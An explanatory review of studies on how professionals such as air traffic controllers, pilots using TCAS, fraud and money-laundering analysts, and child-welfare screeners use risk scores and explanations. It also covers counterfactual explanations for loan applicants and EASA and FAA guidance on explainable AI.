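Five of the eight controllers saw no use for explanations when they doubted a new system, although designers often hope that explanations will win over doubtful users. One argued that people who distrust a system will also be sceptical of its explanations. For live work, the controllers suggested short messages that they could switch off, a "Why?" button that highlights the relevant traffic, and a preview of what would happen if they accepted the advice.

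### How controllers judge the tools they have

UK air traffic controllers already use software that predicts conflicts and is sometimes wrong. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed work in two operations rooms and talked with 12 controllers for about an hour each. One said that at least half of the conflicts a tool flagged were not real, so controllers had to become good at ruling out the false ones. Another thought a tool was right about 90 percent of the time and watched it more closely in situations where it had misled them before.

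Procter and Rouncefield call this knowledge of where a tool is reliable its "trust contours". In Lee and See's terms, the controllers' trust has high resolution because it differs between kinds of situation. They build it through daily use and by swapping tips with colleagues on their watch, the group that works the same shifts.

*Trust & Air Traffic Control* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, describes how controllers check a tool. They recognise unusual cases in which it tends to fail, draw on their understanding of how it works, and compare its output with other tools. They are also trained never to rely solely on a tool when making a decision. None of these checks requires the tool to give reasons for a single prediction, although understanding how it works is a kind of global explanation.

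Controllers can learn this way only if the tool keeps failing in the same situations long enough for them to notice. If engineers retrain a machine learning model, it may start failing in different situations even though its average accuracy stays the same, which would make the controllers' knowledge out of date. Procter and Rouncefield expect that controllers will need both training and explanations to learn when AI agents are reliable. Their study describes how controllers decide which warnings to dismiss, but it does not report how often a dismissed warning was real.

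### Two agents that show which aircraft matter

Project Bluebird, a partnership between the UK air traffic control company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, is developing AI agents that could propose instructions for aircraft. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while watching two of these agents, Hawk and Falcon, run a simulated sector. Hawk follows rules and decides one instruction at a time. Falcon searches for the best combination of plans for several aircraft.

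The screen marked the traffic that the agent classed as relevant to a selected aircraft, meaning other aircraft that could come too close to it and so limited what it could do. A list showed the agent's recent instructions. With Falcon, the screen also showed the planned paths.

The marks helped controllers find faults. Hawk treated an aircraft called TomJet as relevant because a faster one was behind it. The controllers pointed out that the faster aircraft was gaining at only 12 knots, so it would take 25 minutes to close a gap of 5 nautical miles. They concluded that TomJet had never been relevant and that Hawk was too cautious. As with the heatmaps in the factory experiment, the explanation pointed to something the user could check independently.

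The display did not explain every fault. Hawk kept giving headings to another aircraft that could have resumed its own navigation. The controllers recognised this as poor controlling but could not work out why Hawk did it. They also found Falcon harder to interpret, because its screen showed plans for many aircraft at once.

The controllers' trust depended on the agents' competence. When an agent repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft, the controllers became steadily more negative about it. Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers may distrust even a transparent, safe agent if its work falls short of their professional standards. In this case, explanations gave the controllers reasons to trust the agent less.

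The findings are preliminary. The paper does not give the number of controllers, and no group watched the same agents without the marks, so controllers might have noticed some of the faults without them. The published examples concern excessive caution and clumsy control, and discussing these at leisure is easier than catching a dangerous instruction in a busy sector.

### Pilots who want to rely on the system

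Before the simulator trial in which pilots chose where to land, Zhang, Storath and colleagues interviewed eight pilots about software for the same task (*Resilience Through Appropriation*, 2023). Seven flew for German airlines, and the eighth had flown fighter jets. The researchers showed the pilots two mock-ups, one that ranked airports and one that pointed out possible problems throughout the flight.

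Seven of the eight said they would use such a system only if they could rely on it. They did not want to wonder whether it was correct while making the decision. One said this would take more effort than deciding without the system. Yet six said they would double-check its output, and five said they would make their own decision first.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that pilots want to fit the software into their own way of making decisions, rather than have questioning it become their main task. But the pilots may also have given inconsistent answers because they were imagining a system they had never used, which is how the researchers explain some other contradictions in the interviews.

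Five pilots stressed the importance of transparency. They wanted to know what had led to an assessment, how old the data were and where the data came from. These questions have short answers that a pilot can check. None of the five asked how the software would work.

Four pilots said they would need to get to know the system during normal flights. One had experienced only four or five diversions in 12 years, which is too few to learn, as controllers do, when to trust a tool and when not to.

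The simulator trial suggests that the pilots may not double-check as they intend to. One interviewee had once avoided Hanover because much of Hamburg's traffic might also divert there, but most pilots in the trial's recommendations group overlooked that traffic.

### How TCAS works

Pilots are already expected to follow one automated system immediately, without checking its advice. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) is a last resort for when two aircraft have come too close and other safeguards have failed. It works in these steps:

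1. TCAS sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply. From the replies it estimates each aircraft's distance, altitude and closing speed.
2. If another aircraft may become a threat, TCAS issues a traffic advisory, which prompts the crew to look for it and prepare to act.
3. If the danger grows, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which is a command such as "climb", "descend" or "level off". The crew hear the command, and an instrument shows which vertical speeds to avoid.
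4. TCAS reassesses the situation every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse the command.

When both aircraft receive commands, the two systems coordinate so that, for example, one climbs while the other descends. The crew can usually see the other aircraft on a display, so they know roughly what the danger is. But TCAS does not explain why they should climb rather than descend.

Pilots would have little time to read an explanation of a TCAS alert. The standard model of a pilot's response, described in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), allows five seconds to react. An aircraft in level flight then needs about three more seconds to reach the usual descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute.

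Guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, therefore leaves pilots little discretion. Pilots must disconnect the autopilot and follow the command promptly and smoothly, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. They must tell the controller if they depart from an instruction, and return to their assigned altitude once the danger has passed.

### Überlingen

A collision on 1 July 2002 shows why a TCAS command has to take priority over a controller's instruction. A DHL cargo aircraft and a Russian charter jet were converging at the same altitude over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller told the charter crew to descend, while their TCAS commanded them to climb. The charter crew followed the controller, and the cargo crew followed their own TCAS command to descend. The aircraft collided, killing 71 people (Fortune, 2015).

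The two TCAS commands were compatible, but they could work only if both crews followed them. A pilot who acts on independent judgement may undo the coordination, even if the decision seems sensible from one cockpit. A runway warning is different because an operator who doubts it can check the surface without interfering with anyone else's response.

A short reason, such as "other aircraft descending", might have helped the charter crew see that the controller's instruction was dangerous. But a clear rule to follow TCAS would have led them to the same action without having to read or weigh a reason.

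Learmount, a journalist at FlightGlobal, describes a similar mistake by a Boeing 767 pilot, who disregarded a command to descend and followed a controller instead. In another case, a pilot misunderstood the command "adjust vertical speed", which always means to climb or descend more slowly. The current version of TCAS uses the clearer command "level off", which would have helped that pilot more than a reason for the original command.

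### How often pilots follow the commands

EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, has measured how pilots respond in service. Michalski and Drozdowski found 1,256 initial commands in 12 months of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. The data covered more than nine million flight hours, so there was about one initial command for every 7,000 hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one about every nine years, so pilots have to learn the response mainly in training.

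The researchers analysed 1,176 commands that lasted at least eight seconds, leaving out some types they could not assess. They measured compliance in two ways. Method A checks whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed after eight seconds. Method B allows for the pilot's reaction time and for how quickly the aircraft can change its vertical speed.

| Response after eight seconds | Method A | Method B |
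|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | Not counted separately | 9% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

Method A probably exaggerates the problem of opposite responses. Its figure of 34 percent spread widely, and IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, repeated it and called the trend alarming. But most of the commands were to level off, and the aircraft were typically climbing or descending at more than 2,100 feet per minute when the command came. A pilot climbing at that rate who took five seconds to react and then responded exactly as expected would still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute after eight seconds, which Method A can count as an opposite response.

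IATA now recommends Method B and planned in 2025 to add it to the safety data it shares with airlines. Even by Method B, pilots fully followed only slightly more than half of the commands. They fully followed about a third at most of the commands to climb or descend by either method, and this share did not improve when the researchers allowed more time.

Many level-off commands occur when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned altitude and another aircraft is 1,000 feet beyond that altitude. The crew already intend to level off, but TCAS calculates the risk from the closing speed and does not take their plan into account. Pilots who wait until the assigned altitude to level off may therefore be using information that the system lacks. They will usually be right that there was no danger, but they cannot be sure that the other aircraft will also stay at its altitude.

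Ignoring a command to climb or descend is harder to defend. In encounters where the aircraft passed within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, aircraft that followed such a command had an average vertical separation of about 460 feet, compared with about 280 feet for those that did not respond. These averages were calculated from the published results for Method B and cover only seven aircraft that followed the command and 26 that did not respond. One of those 26 passed 24 feet above or below the other aircraft.

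### Why pilots do not comply

EUROCONTROL and IATA surveyed 3,800 pilots from 95 countries to find out why pilots ignore commands. Radar data cannot show the reasons, and Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate them. According to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed*, pilots reported not following 15 percent of commands. The most common reason (45 percent) was that they could see the other aircraft.

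This explanation only partly fits the radar data. Other traffic should be easier to see and judge at low altitude, where aircraft fly more slowly, but Michalski and Drozdowski found poor compliance at high altitude too. A pilot may also watch the wrong aircraft or misjudge its path.

The 15 percent is much lower than the 45 percent not fully followed in the radar result. However, most of the pilots in that 45 percent moved in the right direction but too slowly or too little, and they may have thought they were complying. By Method B, pilots did not respond or did the opposite in only 10 percent of cases, although this rose to 27 percent for commands to climb or descend.

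If pilots disregard TCAS advisories mainly because they think they know better, reasons might persuade some of them to comply. The limited evidence is more favourable to training. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) reports an experiment in which pilots fully complied in 68 percent of runs. A training programme was effective, while changes to a display, probably the traffic display, had no significant effect. Those changes may not have included reasons, so this is only indirect evidence against explanations.

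Service records also suggest that training and supervision affect whether pilots follow commands. By Method B, airline pilots followed 59 percent of commands and business jet pilots followed 40 percent. Airline pilots also followed a higher share of every common type of command. Both groups received the same kinds of command without reasons, so the absence of explanations cannot account for the gap. Differences other than training and supervision could have contributed.

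Training is still uneven. The *TCAS RA Survey* reports that about 5 percent of the pilots who had not followed a command had received no TCAS training in the previous five years. Some rarer commands require an aircraft to cross the other aircraft's altitude, and training covered these only about 30 percent of the time.

Manufacturers have also tried to rely less on the pilot's response. An Airbus function slows an aircraft earlier as it approaches its assigned altitude, which prevents many level-off commands. On some aircraft, the autopilot can also fly the manoeuvre. In Pritchett and Fleming's experiment, automation increased the number of runs with full compliance, but it greatly reduced the share of time in compliance for climbs that crossed the other aircraft's altitude.

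### What supports reliance when seconds count

The evidence for following TCAS comes from outside the cockpit. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* reports that safety studies confirmed a significant benefit, and that poor responses by pilots would seriously reduce it. Engineers can test the system on large numbers of simulated encounters, regulators can require pilots to follow its alerts, and airlines can train them to do so. The pilot then needs a reason to trust the system in general, which training can provide years before an alert.

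The compliance figures show that testing and rules are not enough on their own to ensure compliance. They do not show whether reasons would help, because every pilot in the radar data received commands without them. An airline could test this by reviewing the recorded traffic with crews after each alert, explaining why TCAS selected that manoeuvre, and comparing their later compliance with that of crews who received only the usual training. The explanation would come after the event, when the eight controllers most wanted it.

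Whether operators should obey an alert without checking it also depends on how good the system is. TCAS has a narrow task, and its designers know which manoeuvres can separate two aircraft. Most of the Oslo runway model's warnings were not confirmed by landings, so an airport could not sensibly close a runway after every warning. Airport operators also usually have more than five seconds to check.

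## Studies of professionals who assess fraud, credit and child-safety risk

Most risk assessors have more time than a pilot responding to a TCAS alert. Fraud analysts spend about a minute on each payment. Teams that screen child-safety reports in Colorado spend about ten minutes on each, according to MIT's *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers*.

Professionals in different jobs see different kinds of cases. At one large online retailer, software approves the payments with the lowest fraud scores and rejects those with the highest, so analysts mostly see the uncertain ones. Anti-money-laundering analysts at banks mostly see false alarms. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes large numbers of alerts that rarely lead to a suspicious activity report but still take time to review and document.

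### Fraud analysts with and without reasons

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) asked three professional fraud analysts to accept or decline real payments to the retailer, all from the uncertain range. The analysts first reviewed 200 payments using only the payment details, such as the shipping address, and then 200 with the model's score added. Finally, they reviewed 300 payments with each of three kinds of explanation, which showed the six factors with the largest attributions alongside the details and score. The attributions came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, another attribution method for tree models.

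| Display | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 62% | 36% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 51% | 25% | 44.6 |
| With LIME | 59% | 27% | 50.3 |
| With SHAP | 60% | 31% | 45.7 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 57% | 26% | 43.0 |

Seeing a score without an explanation made the analysts faster but less accurate (p = .08, significant at the study's 10 percent threshold). Adding explanations appeared to recover most of the lost accuracy, but none of them differed significantly from the score alone.

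The same three analysts took part in a follow-up by Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. The follow-up kept the actual fraud rate for payments in the uncertain range, 15 percent, whereas half of the payments in the earlier study were fraudulent. The analysts reviewed 500 payments with each display and could pass suspicious ones to a senior colleague, as they can at work. The researchers also added two kinds of sham explanation, one listing random factors and the other irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

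They also counted the cost of errors. They assumed that approving a fraudulent $100 payment costs the retailer $300, because it loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud. They put the cost of rejecting a legitimate $100 payment at $80, because the customer may pay another way but may also never return. The table gives the resulting loss as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would have earned.

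| Display | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 |
| With random factors | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant factors | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 |

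This time the score alone made the analysts faster and more accurate. The times include a ten-minute penalty for each payment referred to a senior colleague, and fewer referrals account for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. Adding real explanations slowed the analysts down again without significantly improving their decisions, and sham explanations had similar results.

The analysts said they were sure of their decision 24 percent of the time with the score alone and 27 to 36 percent with real explanations. They were less confident with the sham explanations and rated the information much worse. They could evidently tell a sensible explanation from a senseless one, but this did not improve their decisions.

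Analysts were most accurate with LIME but also lost the most revenue with it, because they approved more payments and caught less fraud than with the score alone. Approving every payment would have been correct 85 percent of the time, more often than the analysts were with any display. But that would have cost the retailer about 13 percent of its revenue if fraudulent and legitimate payments were of similar value.

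Analysts caught less fraud with every kind of explanation, real or sham, than with the score alone. The differences were not statistically significant, and each display was tested on only about 75 fraudulent payments, but a retailer would want a larger test before adding explanations.

### Why the follow-up was more sceptical

Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain from explanations in their earlier study was not statistically significant, but Amarasinghe and colleagues describe it as significant. The two studies' results therefore differ less on explanations than on the score alone, which reduced accuracy in one study and raised it in the other.

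The artificial share of fraud explains part of the conflict, because analysts who expect most payments to be legitimate will miss a lot of fraud when half of the payments are fraudulent. The share also affects which display looks best. Seeing only the details would have lost its advantage in the 2021 study if the analysts had made errors at the same rates in a sample with 15 percent fraud. Their accuracy would then have been about 77 percent with details only, 72 percent with the score and 78 to 81 percent with explanations.

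Explanations would still have looked better than the bare score, so the mix cannot fully explain the follow-up's less favourable result. Chance may have played a part, given the small samples, and so may practice, because the analysts always saw the bare score before the explanations. In the follow-up they also saw SHAP first among the explanations and the sham ones last, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that they gradually learned to ignore explanations. With only three analysts, neither study can show how fraud teams in general would respond.

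The follow-up's result fits the idea that explanations help when they give people something new to check. These analysts could already see the payment's details, and the researchers suspect the model relied on the same signals as the analysts. In interviews, the analysts said the explanations helped them decide where to look. They wanted to know whether the highlighted information was accurate and how it compared with past decisions. They also suggested using the explanations to rearrange the screen so they would not have to read every detail.

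### Written reasons for money-laundering alerts

Some newer systems replace the list of factors with a written explanation. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes one that looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money. One model flags an account, and a language model writes an explanation of why it was flagged. Three full-time analysts used the system for a month. The share of alerts that proved worthwhile rose from 61 percent under the older rules to over 89 percent, while the number of alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. That implies roughly 270 worthwhile alerts a month instead of 130, and about 30 false ones instead of 80.

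The analysts said the written reasons made alerts easier to sort and pointed out warning signs they did not usually monitor. But the detection model and the explanations changed at the same time, so better detection could account for the whole improvement. If the analysts' verdicts determined which alerts counted as worthwhile, persuasive reasons could also have raised the figure without improving the alerts. A bank could separate these effects by hiding the reasons for a random half of the alerts and having someone who has not read the reasons review the verdicts.

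*Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026) compared two kinds of explanation for suspicious cryptocurrency transactions. Twenty-four anti-money-laundering professionals rated an explanation that traced the path of the money higher than one that listed factors. They said they had to work out what the person behind the transactions intended when given the list. A path also gives an investigator specific transfers to check. The reported results are ratings, so they do not show whether the professionals identified more crime.

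### A miscalculated score in Allegheny County

In 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave the workers on its child-abuse hotline a score from 1 to 20 for each report. The score came from a model that used records of past child welfare cases, criminal justice, public benefits and behavioural health to predict whether a child would be removed from home or reported again. Workers saw the score without an explanation and decided whether to send an investigator. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, the screen labelled the investigation mandatory, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

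The county later discovered that a technical fault had entered zeros for some of the model's inputs, so some of the displayed scores were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. They used 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate.

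The workers often compensated for scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they sent an investigator in almost 60 percent of the cases whose true score was higher than the one shown, compared with about 30 percent of the others. The investigations supported these choices, since more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low were accepted for services, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated families in that range.

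Scores that were too high had a less consistent effect. Workers were less likely to investigate when a case was wrongly labelled mandatory, but they still investigated 57 percent of those cases, compared with 66 percent of all cases labelled mandatory. Some of those investigations may have been justified, since most of the errors were small and a family just below the threshold could still be at high risk. Outside the highest range of scores, workers did not clearly investigate less when the score was too high.

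De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers succeeded partly because they could still look up the correct records, and because many had learned the job before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) reports that the decisions of less experienced hotline workers followed the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had once worked without them. As senior staff leave, an agency could lose some of its ability to catch faulty scores.

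Nobody knows whether explanations would have helped. A worker who saw "past referrals: 0" next to the name of a family with a long file would probably have spotted the fault. But De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that workers might also have trusted such a summary and stopped checking the original records.

### What the call workers knew and what they wanted

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County to find out how they judged the scores. The workers relied heavily on details from the call. In one case they dismissed a high score that seemed to come mainly from the father's record, because they knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another they investigated despite a low score because a relative who might be dangerous was visiting.

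Workers also considered why someone had called. Separated parents sometimes report each other repeatedly, and workers believed these reports raised the score even when the child was safe. Since 2018 the tool has taken the type of allegation into account, but only in broad categories such as "neglect" or "parent/child conflict".

Most of the workers knew little about how the tool produced its scores, even after years of use. The county had deliberately told them little so that they wouldn't alter the inputs to get the score they wanted. They experimented anyway. Some bet on what the score would be, and others calculated it with and without a family member to see how much that person affected it. An explanation would have given them this information more directly, but it would also have given them the opportunity to manipulate the score, as the county feared.

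The researchers then showed 12 of the workers ideas for a new screen (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022, *Why Do I Care What’s Similar?*), though not everyone saw every idea. Six of eight workers found it helpful to see which factors the tool had and had not considered, partly because they could override a score more confidently if its main factors were irrelevant. All eight who were asked wanted to be able to add or remove factors and see the score change.

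Besides a list of factors, the workers wanted to know how much each one counted and what facts were behind it. One worker, shown "the mother's fourth referral" as a factor, asked what the referrals said, since all four might concern the same incident or come from hostile neighbours. A SHAP value measures how much the factor counted, but the worker would have to read the file to learn about the incident. A useful screen would therefore link each factor to its records.

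All five workers who discussed the purpose of the score agreed that the tool predicted a different risk from the one they were assessing. It estimated the chance that a child would be removed from home within two years, whereas they wanted to know whether the child was in danger now. A local explanation cannot resolve this difference, because it only gives reasons for the prediction about removal.

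Correct explanations may also confuse professionals. The developers of Sibyl, a set of explanation screens for child welfare workers in Colorado, gave MIT News an example. Three previous referrals can lower a child's score, because the average child in the database may have had far more. A worker who doesn't know that average could reasonably conclude that the model is broken. Colorado's screeners also objected to a screen showing similar past cases, saying it could lead to bias or self-fulfilling prophecies. *Sibyl* (2021) reports that the researchers left that screen out of their formal user study.

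### Trials of scores without reasons

Two recent randomised trials suggest that showing workers a risk score can protect children even without an explanation of the score. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers discussed each report. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would enter foster care within two years. The workers knew what kinds of records the model used but were not told why a particular score was high or low.

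The researchers measured outcomes using hospital records, which neither the model nor the workers had. Children in the group with scores had 21 percent fewer injury-related admissions. A combined index of six signs of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was only just significant (p = .046). The number of investigations did not change, so the teams apparently made better choices about which families to visit.

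The teams considered more than the score when deciding which children to investigate. Notes from their meetings suggest that the score prompted them to discuss information it did not include, such as recent changes in the family. The model did not use the current allegation and mostly summarised the family's history with child welfare services. With that summary in hand, workers could spend more of the meeting on what the caller had said. Unlike the fraud analysts, they had important information that the model lacked, and they knew which information that was.

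Grimon and Mills also estimate that workers with scores did better than the algorithm would have done alone, which would meet the strict standard for appropriate reliance. This estimate relies on simulation because the county could not legally or practically let an algorithm decide by itself. No group in the trial saw reasons for the scores, so the trial shows that scores can help without reasons, but not whether adding reasons would help more.

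In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) report a similar benefit at a later stage of the process. In a trial covering 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, supervisors received a risk score along with the usual records. Children with the highest predicted risk were more likely to receive services or enter foster care, and later reports of maltreatment fell.

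Workers do not always use a score this productively. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they rarely changed their decision and tended to explain the score away by saying that the algorithm gave too much weight to the past or lacked context.

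A local explanation could help test the complaint about the past by showing how much of the score came from old records. It could also make it easier for sceptical workers to rationalise disagreeing with the score, since most lists of factors will include at least one they can dismiss. An agency could find out which effect is stronger by repeating one of these trials with a third group that sees both the score and the reasons for it. None of these trials involved loan officers or insurers, who may have less information of their own to compare with a score.

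### What a rejected applicant can do

The person being assessed needs something different from an explanation than the professional does. American lenders must by law give rejected loan applicants reasons, and an applicant usually wants to know how to get approved next time. Counterfactual explanations are designed to show this by identifying the smallest changes that would reverse a decision, as *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) notes.

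Suppose a lender requires 600 points and an applicant has 588. An attribution lists two main reasons for the low score:

| Reason | Points lost | What the applicant can do |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 30 | Nothing soon |
| Card debt at 80 percent of the limit | 20 | Cut it to 50 percent, which restores 12 points |

The short history is the largest reason, but the applicant can reach 600 without changing it by paying off part of the card debt, even though this restores only 12 of the 20 points. If a lender gave only the main reason, its explanation would be true but would not tell the applicant how to reach 600.

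To find such a remedy, software looks for an altered application *x*′ that minimises

*d*(*x*, *x*′), subject to *f*(*x*′) ≥ 600 and *x*′ ∈ *A*.

Here *x* is the original application, *f* is the scoring model and *d* measures how large the change is. *A* is the set of applications the person could realistically submit. Without this restriction, the software might recommend changes the person cannot make, such as becoming ten years older.

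Several changes may satisfy the conditions. Suppose the applicant gains 0.4 points for each percentage point cut from card use, and one point for each further month of credit history. The applicant could cut card use to 50 percent, wait a year, or wait five months and cut card use to 62.5 percent. Which change is smallest depends on how *d* weighs money against time, and the designer cannot know which matters more to a particular applicant. One solution is to offer a choice. In the loan-approval experiment in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), one group saw three counterfactuals for each applicant.

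A remedy can also raise the score without reducing the risk. An applicant who owes $4,000 on a card with a $5,000 limit can lower card use from 80 to 50 percent by paying off $1,500 or by persuading the card company to raise the limit to $8,000. Either change raises the score by 12 points, but with the higher limit the applicant owes as much as before and can borrow more. The model predicts default from high card use because the two tend to occur together. This does not show that lowering the percentage prevents default, just as the Oslo model's treatment of sand does not show what sand does to a runway.

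A counterfactual also does not guarantee approval later. The applicant may spend months paying off debt and then find that the lender has retrained the model or raised the threshold to 610. A lender could avoid this by promising to honour the stated remedy for a fixed period, but it would then have to accept some applicants who are too risky according to its new model.

Sometimes the right response to a rejection is to challenge it. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), which examines how lay people misinterpret explanations of credit decisions, uses a model that is right 73 percent of the time. Such a model rejects some people who would have repaid, and a counterfactual would suggest changes to their finances even though the prediction was wrong. If the lender's record of the card debt is out of date, the remedy is to correct the record, and an attribution may be more useful because it shows the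 applicant which entry to check.

Counterfactuals are harder to justify outside credit. A retailer that told customers how to get a rejected payment approved would also tell thieves. In child protection, most of the information behind a score concerns a family's past, which parents cannot change. They may be able to affect future records, but not always in a way that helps the child. One Allegheny worker worried that the tool counted a parent's use of mental health services as a risk, although keeping up with treatment can be a good sign. A parent who avoided treatment to keep the score down might leave the child in more danger.

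## What aviation and financial rules require

Regulators in aviation and finance also expect reasons for the outputs of automated systems. Their rules are evidence of what regulators think reasons can do, such as help a pilot judge a recommendation or a borrower challenge a refusal, but not evidence that reasons have these effects. For example, a lender can comply with the law by giving every refused applicant an accurate reason, even if no applicant ever uses one to find an error.

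### What EASA asks of an explanation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and drafts aviation safety rules for the EU. Its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an AI application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. This definition covers more than explanations of individual predictions. For example, it could include telling a pilot which weather service supplied the data.

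The paper separates explanations for developers from explanations for operators. Engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators need detailed information about the model to find bias, errors and conditions in which it performs badly. For pilots and controllers, the paper says explanations should help to build trust, anticipate what the system will do and understand its decisions. It does not list finding the system's errors as a benefit for operators.

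How much the operator needs to know depends on what the system does:

| Type of system | EASA's example | Explanation for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Adds to the user's information (level 1A) | Better detection of nearby traffic | Nothing beyond existing display rules |
| Helps the user decide (level 1B) | Proposing the best diversion airport | Enough to support the decision |
| Acts under the user's oversight (level 2A) | Detecting and resolving conflicts | Enough to cooperate, without too much to read |
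| Acts with no user (level 3B) | Fully autonomous flight | None |

A system that only estimates how slippery a runway is might fall into the first row, in which case EASA would ask for no new explanation. A system that recommends closing the runway would be closer to the second row.

From the second row on, the developer must make explanations relevant, meaning that users can judge from them whether a decision is appropriate. This comes closer to requiring operators to catch errors. EASA suggests including the system's goal, the conditions it was trained for, the factors it considered and their weights, any trade-offs, and its data sources. Of these, a feature attribution supplies only the factors and their weights.

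The diversion software in the simulator trial would have failed this test. Its warnings did not cover the traffic heading for Hanover, so a pilot could not have used them to judge whether Hanover was a good choice.

How detailed an explanation should be depends on the user's expertise, how urgent the situation is and how far the user already trusts the system. EASA wants explanations to be short when time is short, and accepts that in a time-critical situation an explanation may not help until afterwards. It also counts what users learned about the system in training, which it calls latent explainability. Pilots rely on this kind of knowledge when they follow a TCAS command. But a system should tell the crew before it lowers the landing gear, because that changes how the aircraft flies.

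Some of this guidance rests on poorly supported assumptions. EASA expects that users with little trust in a system may ask for more detail and then accept its decision. But five of the eight controllers interviewed by Fennedy and colleagues saw no use for explanations when they doubted a new system. Elsewhere in the paper, EASA more cautiously treats explanations as one of many influences on trust and notes that an explanation warning of a malfunction will not increase trust.

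The developer must also ensure that each explanation is valid. EASA suggests ways to meet most of its other requirements for explanations, but not this one. This matters because a list of factors can describe the model correctly and still be a poor guide to actual conditions, as with the Oslo system's attribution for sand. EASA acknowledges that current technology may not yet be able to meet some of the paper's objectives.

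### Testing and operating limits

Explanations are only one part of EASA's approach. The developer must also show that the training data cover the conditions in which the system will work, that the model performs well on new data, and that small disturbances do not disrupt its performance. In use, the system must check that its inputs stay within those conditions, estimate the uncertainty of each output, and alert users when relying on it is no longer safe.

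These checks can catch a problem that an attribution misses. Suppose a runway model was trained only on temperatures above −20 °C and tonight's reading is −28 °C. SHAP will still produce attributions that add up to the prediction, but a check on the operating limits would show the operator that the reading is colder than anything in the training data.

EASA also wants systems to record enough data for investigators to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident. These records could help the controllers who wanted reasons mainly for their reports.

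In a paper for a September 2026 conference of civil aviation directors, EASA (2026) ties the amount of testing an AI tool needs to whether anyone checks its output. An organisation may not need to have the tool formally qualified if people fully and independently verify its results, but it does if they rely on the results without such checks. Under this approach, an explanation shown with the output would not be enough to avoid qualification, because it comes from the system that needs checking.

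The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) puts even less weight on explanations. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) focuses on how to show that a system is safe. It distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn in use. Engineers can expect test results for a fixed system to hold, but a system that keeps learning may behave differently after the test. The FAA plans to start with uses where a failure would do little harm, gain experience, and build on existing certification methods and industry standards.

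The two agencies also differ in how they describe the operator's relationship with the system. EASA uses the term "human-AI teaming" for systems that share tasks with a pilot or controller, and these systems must provide enough explanation for the user to work with them. The FAA warns against treating AI as a person and wants responsibility to stay with identifiable people. Its guiding principles do not include a general requirement to give operators reasons for each output. Neither agency accepts explanations in place of evidence that the system works.

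### Where the European aviation rules stand

EASA's 2024 paper is guidance, not binding law, although the agency can refer to it when assessing individual projects. EASA's first formal proposal on AI, published on 10 November 2025, sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the standards become stricter as a system's authority and possible effect on safety increase.

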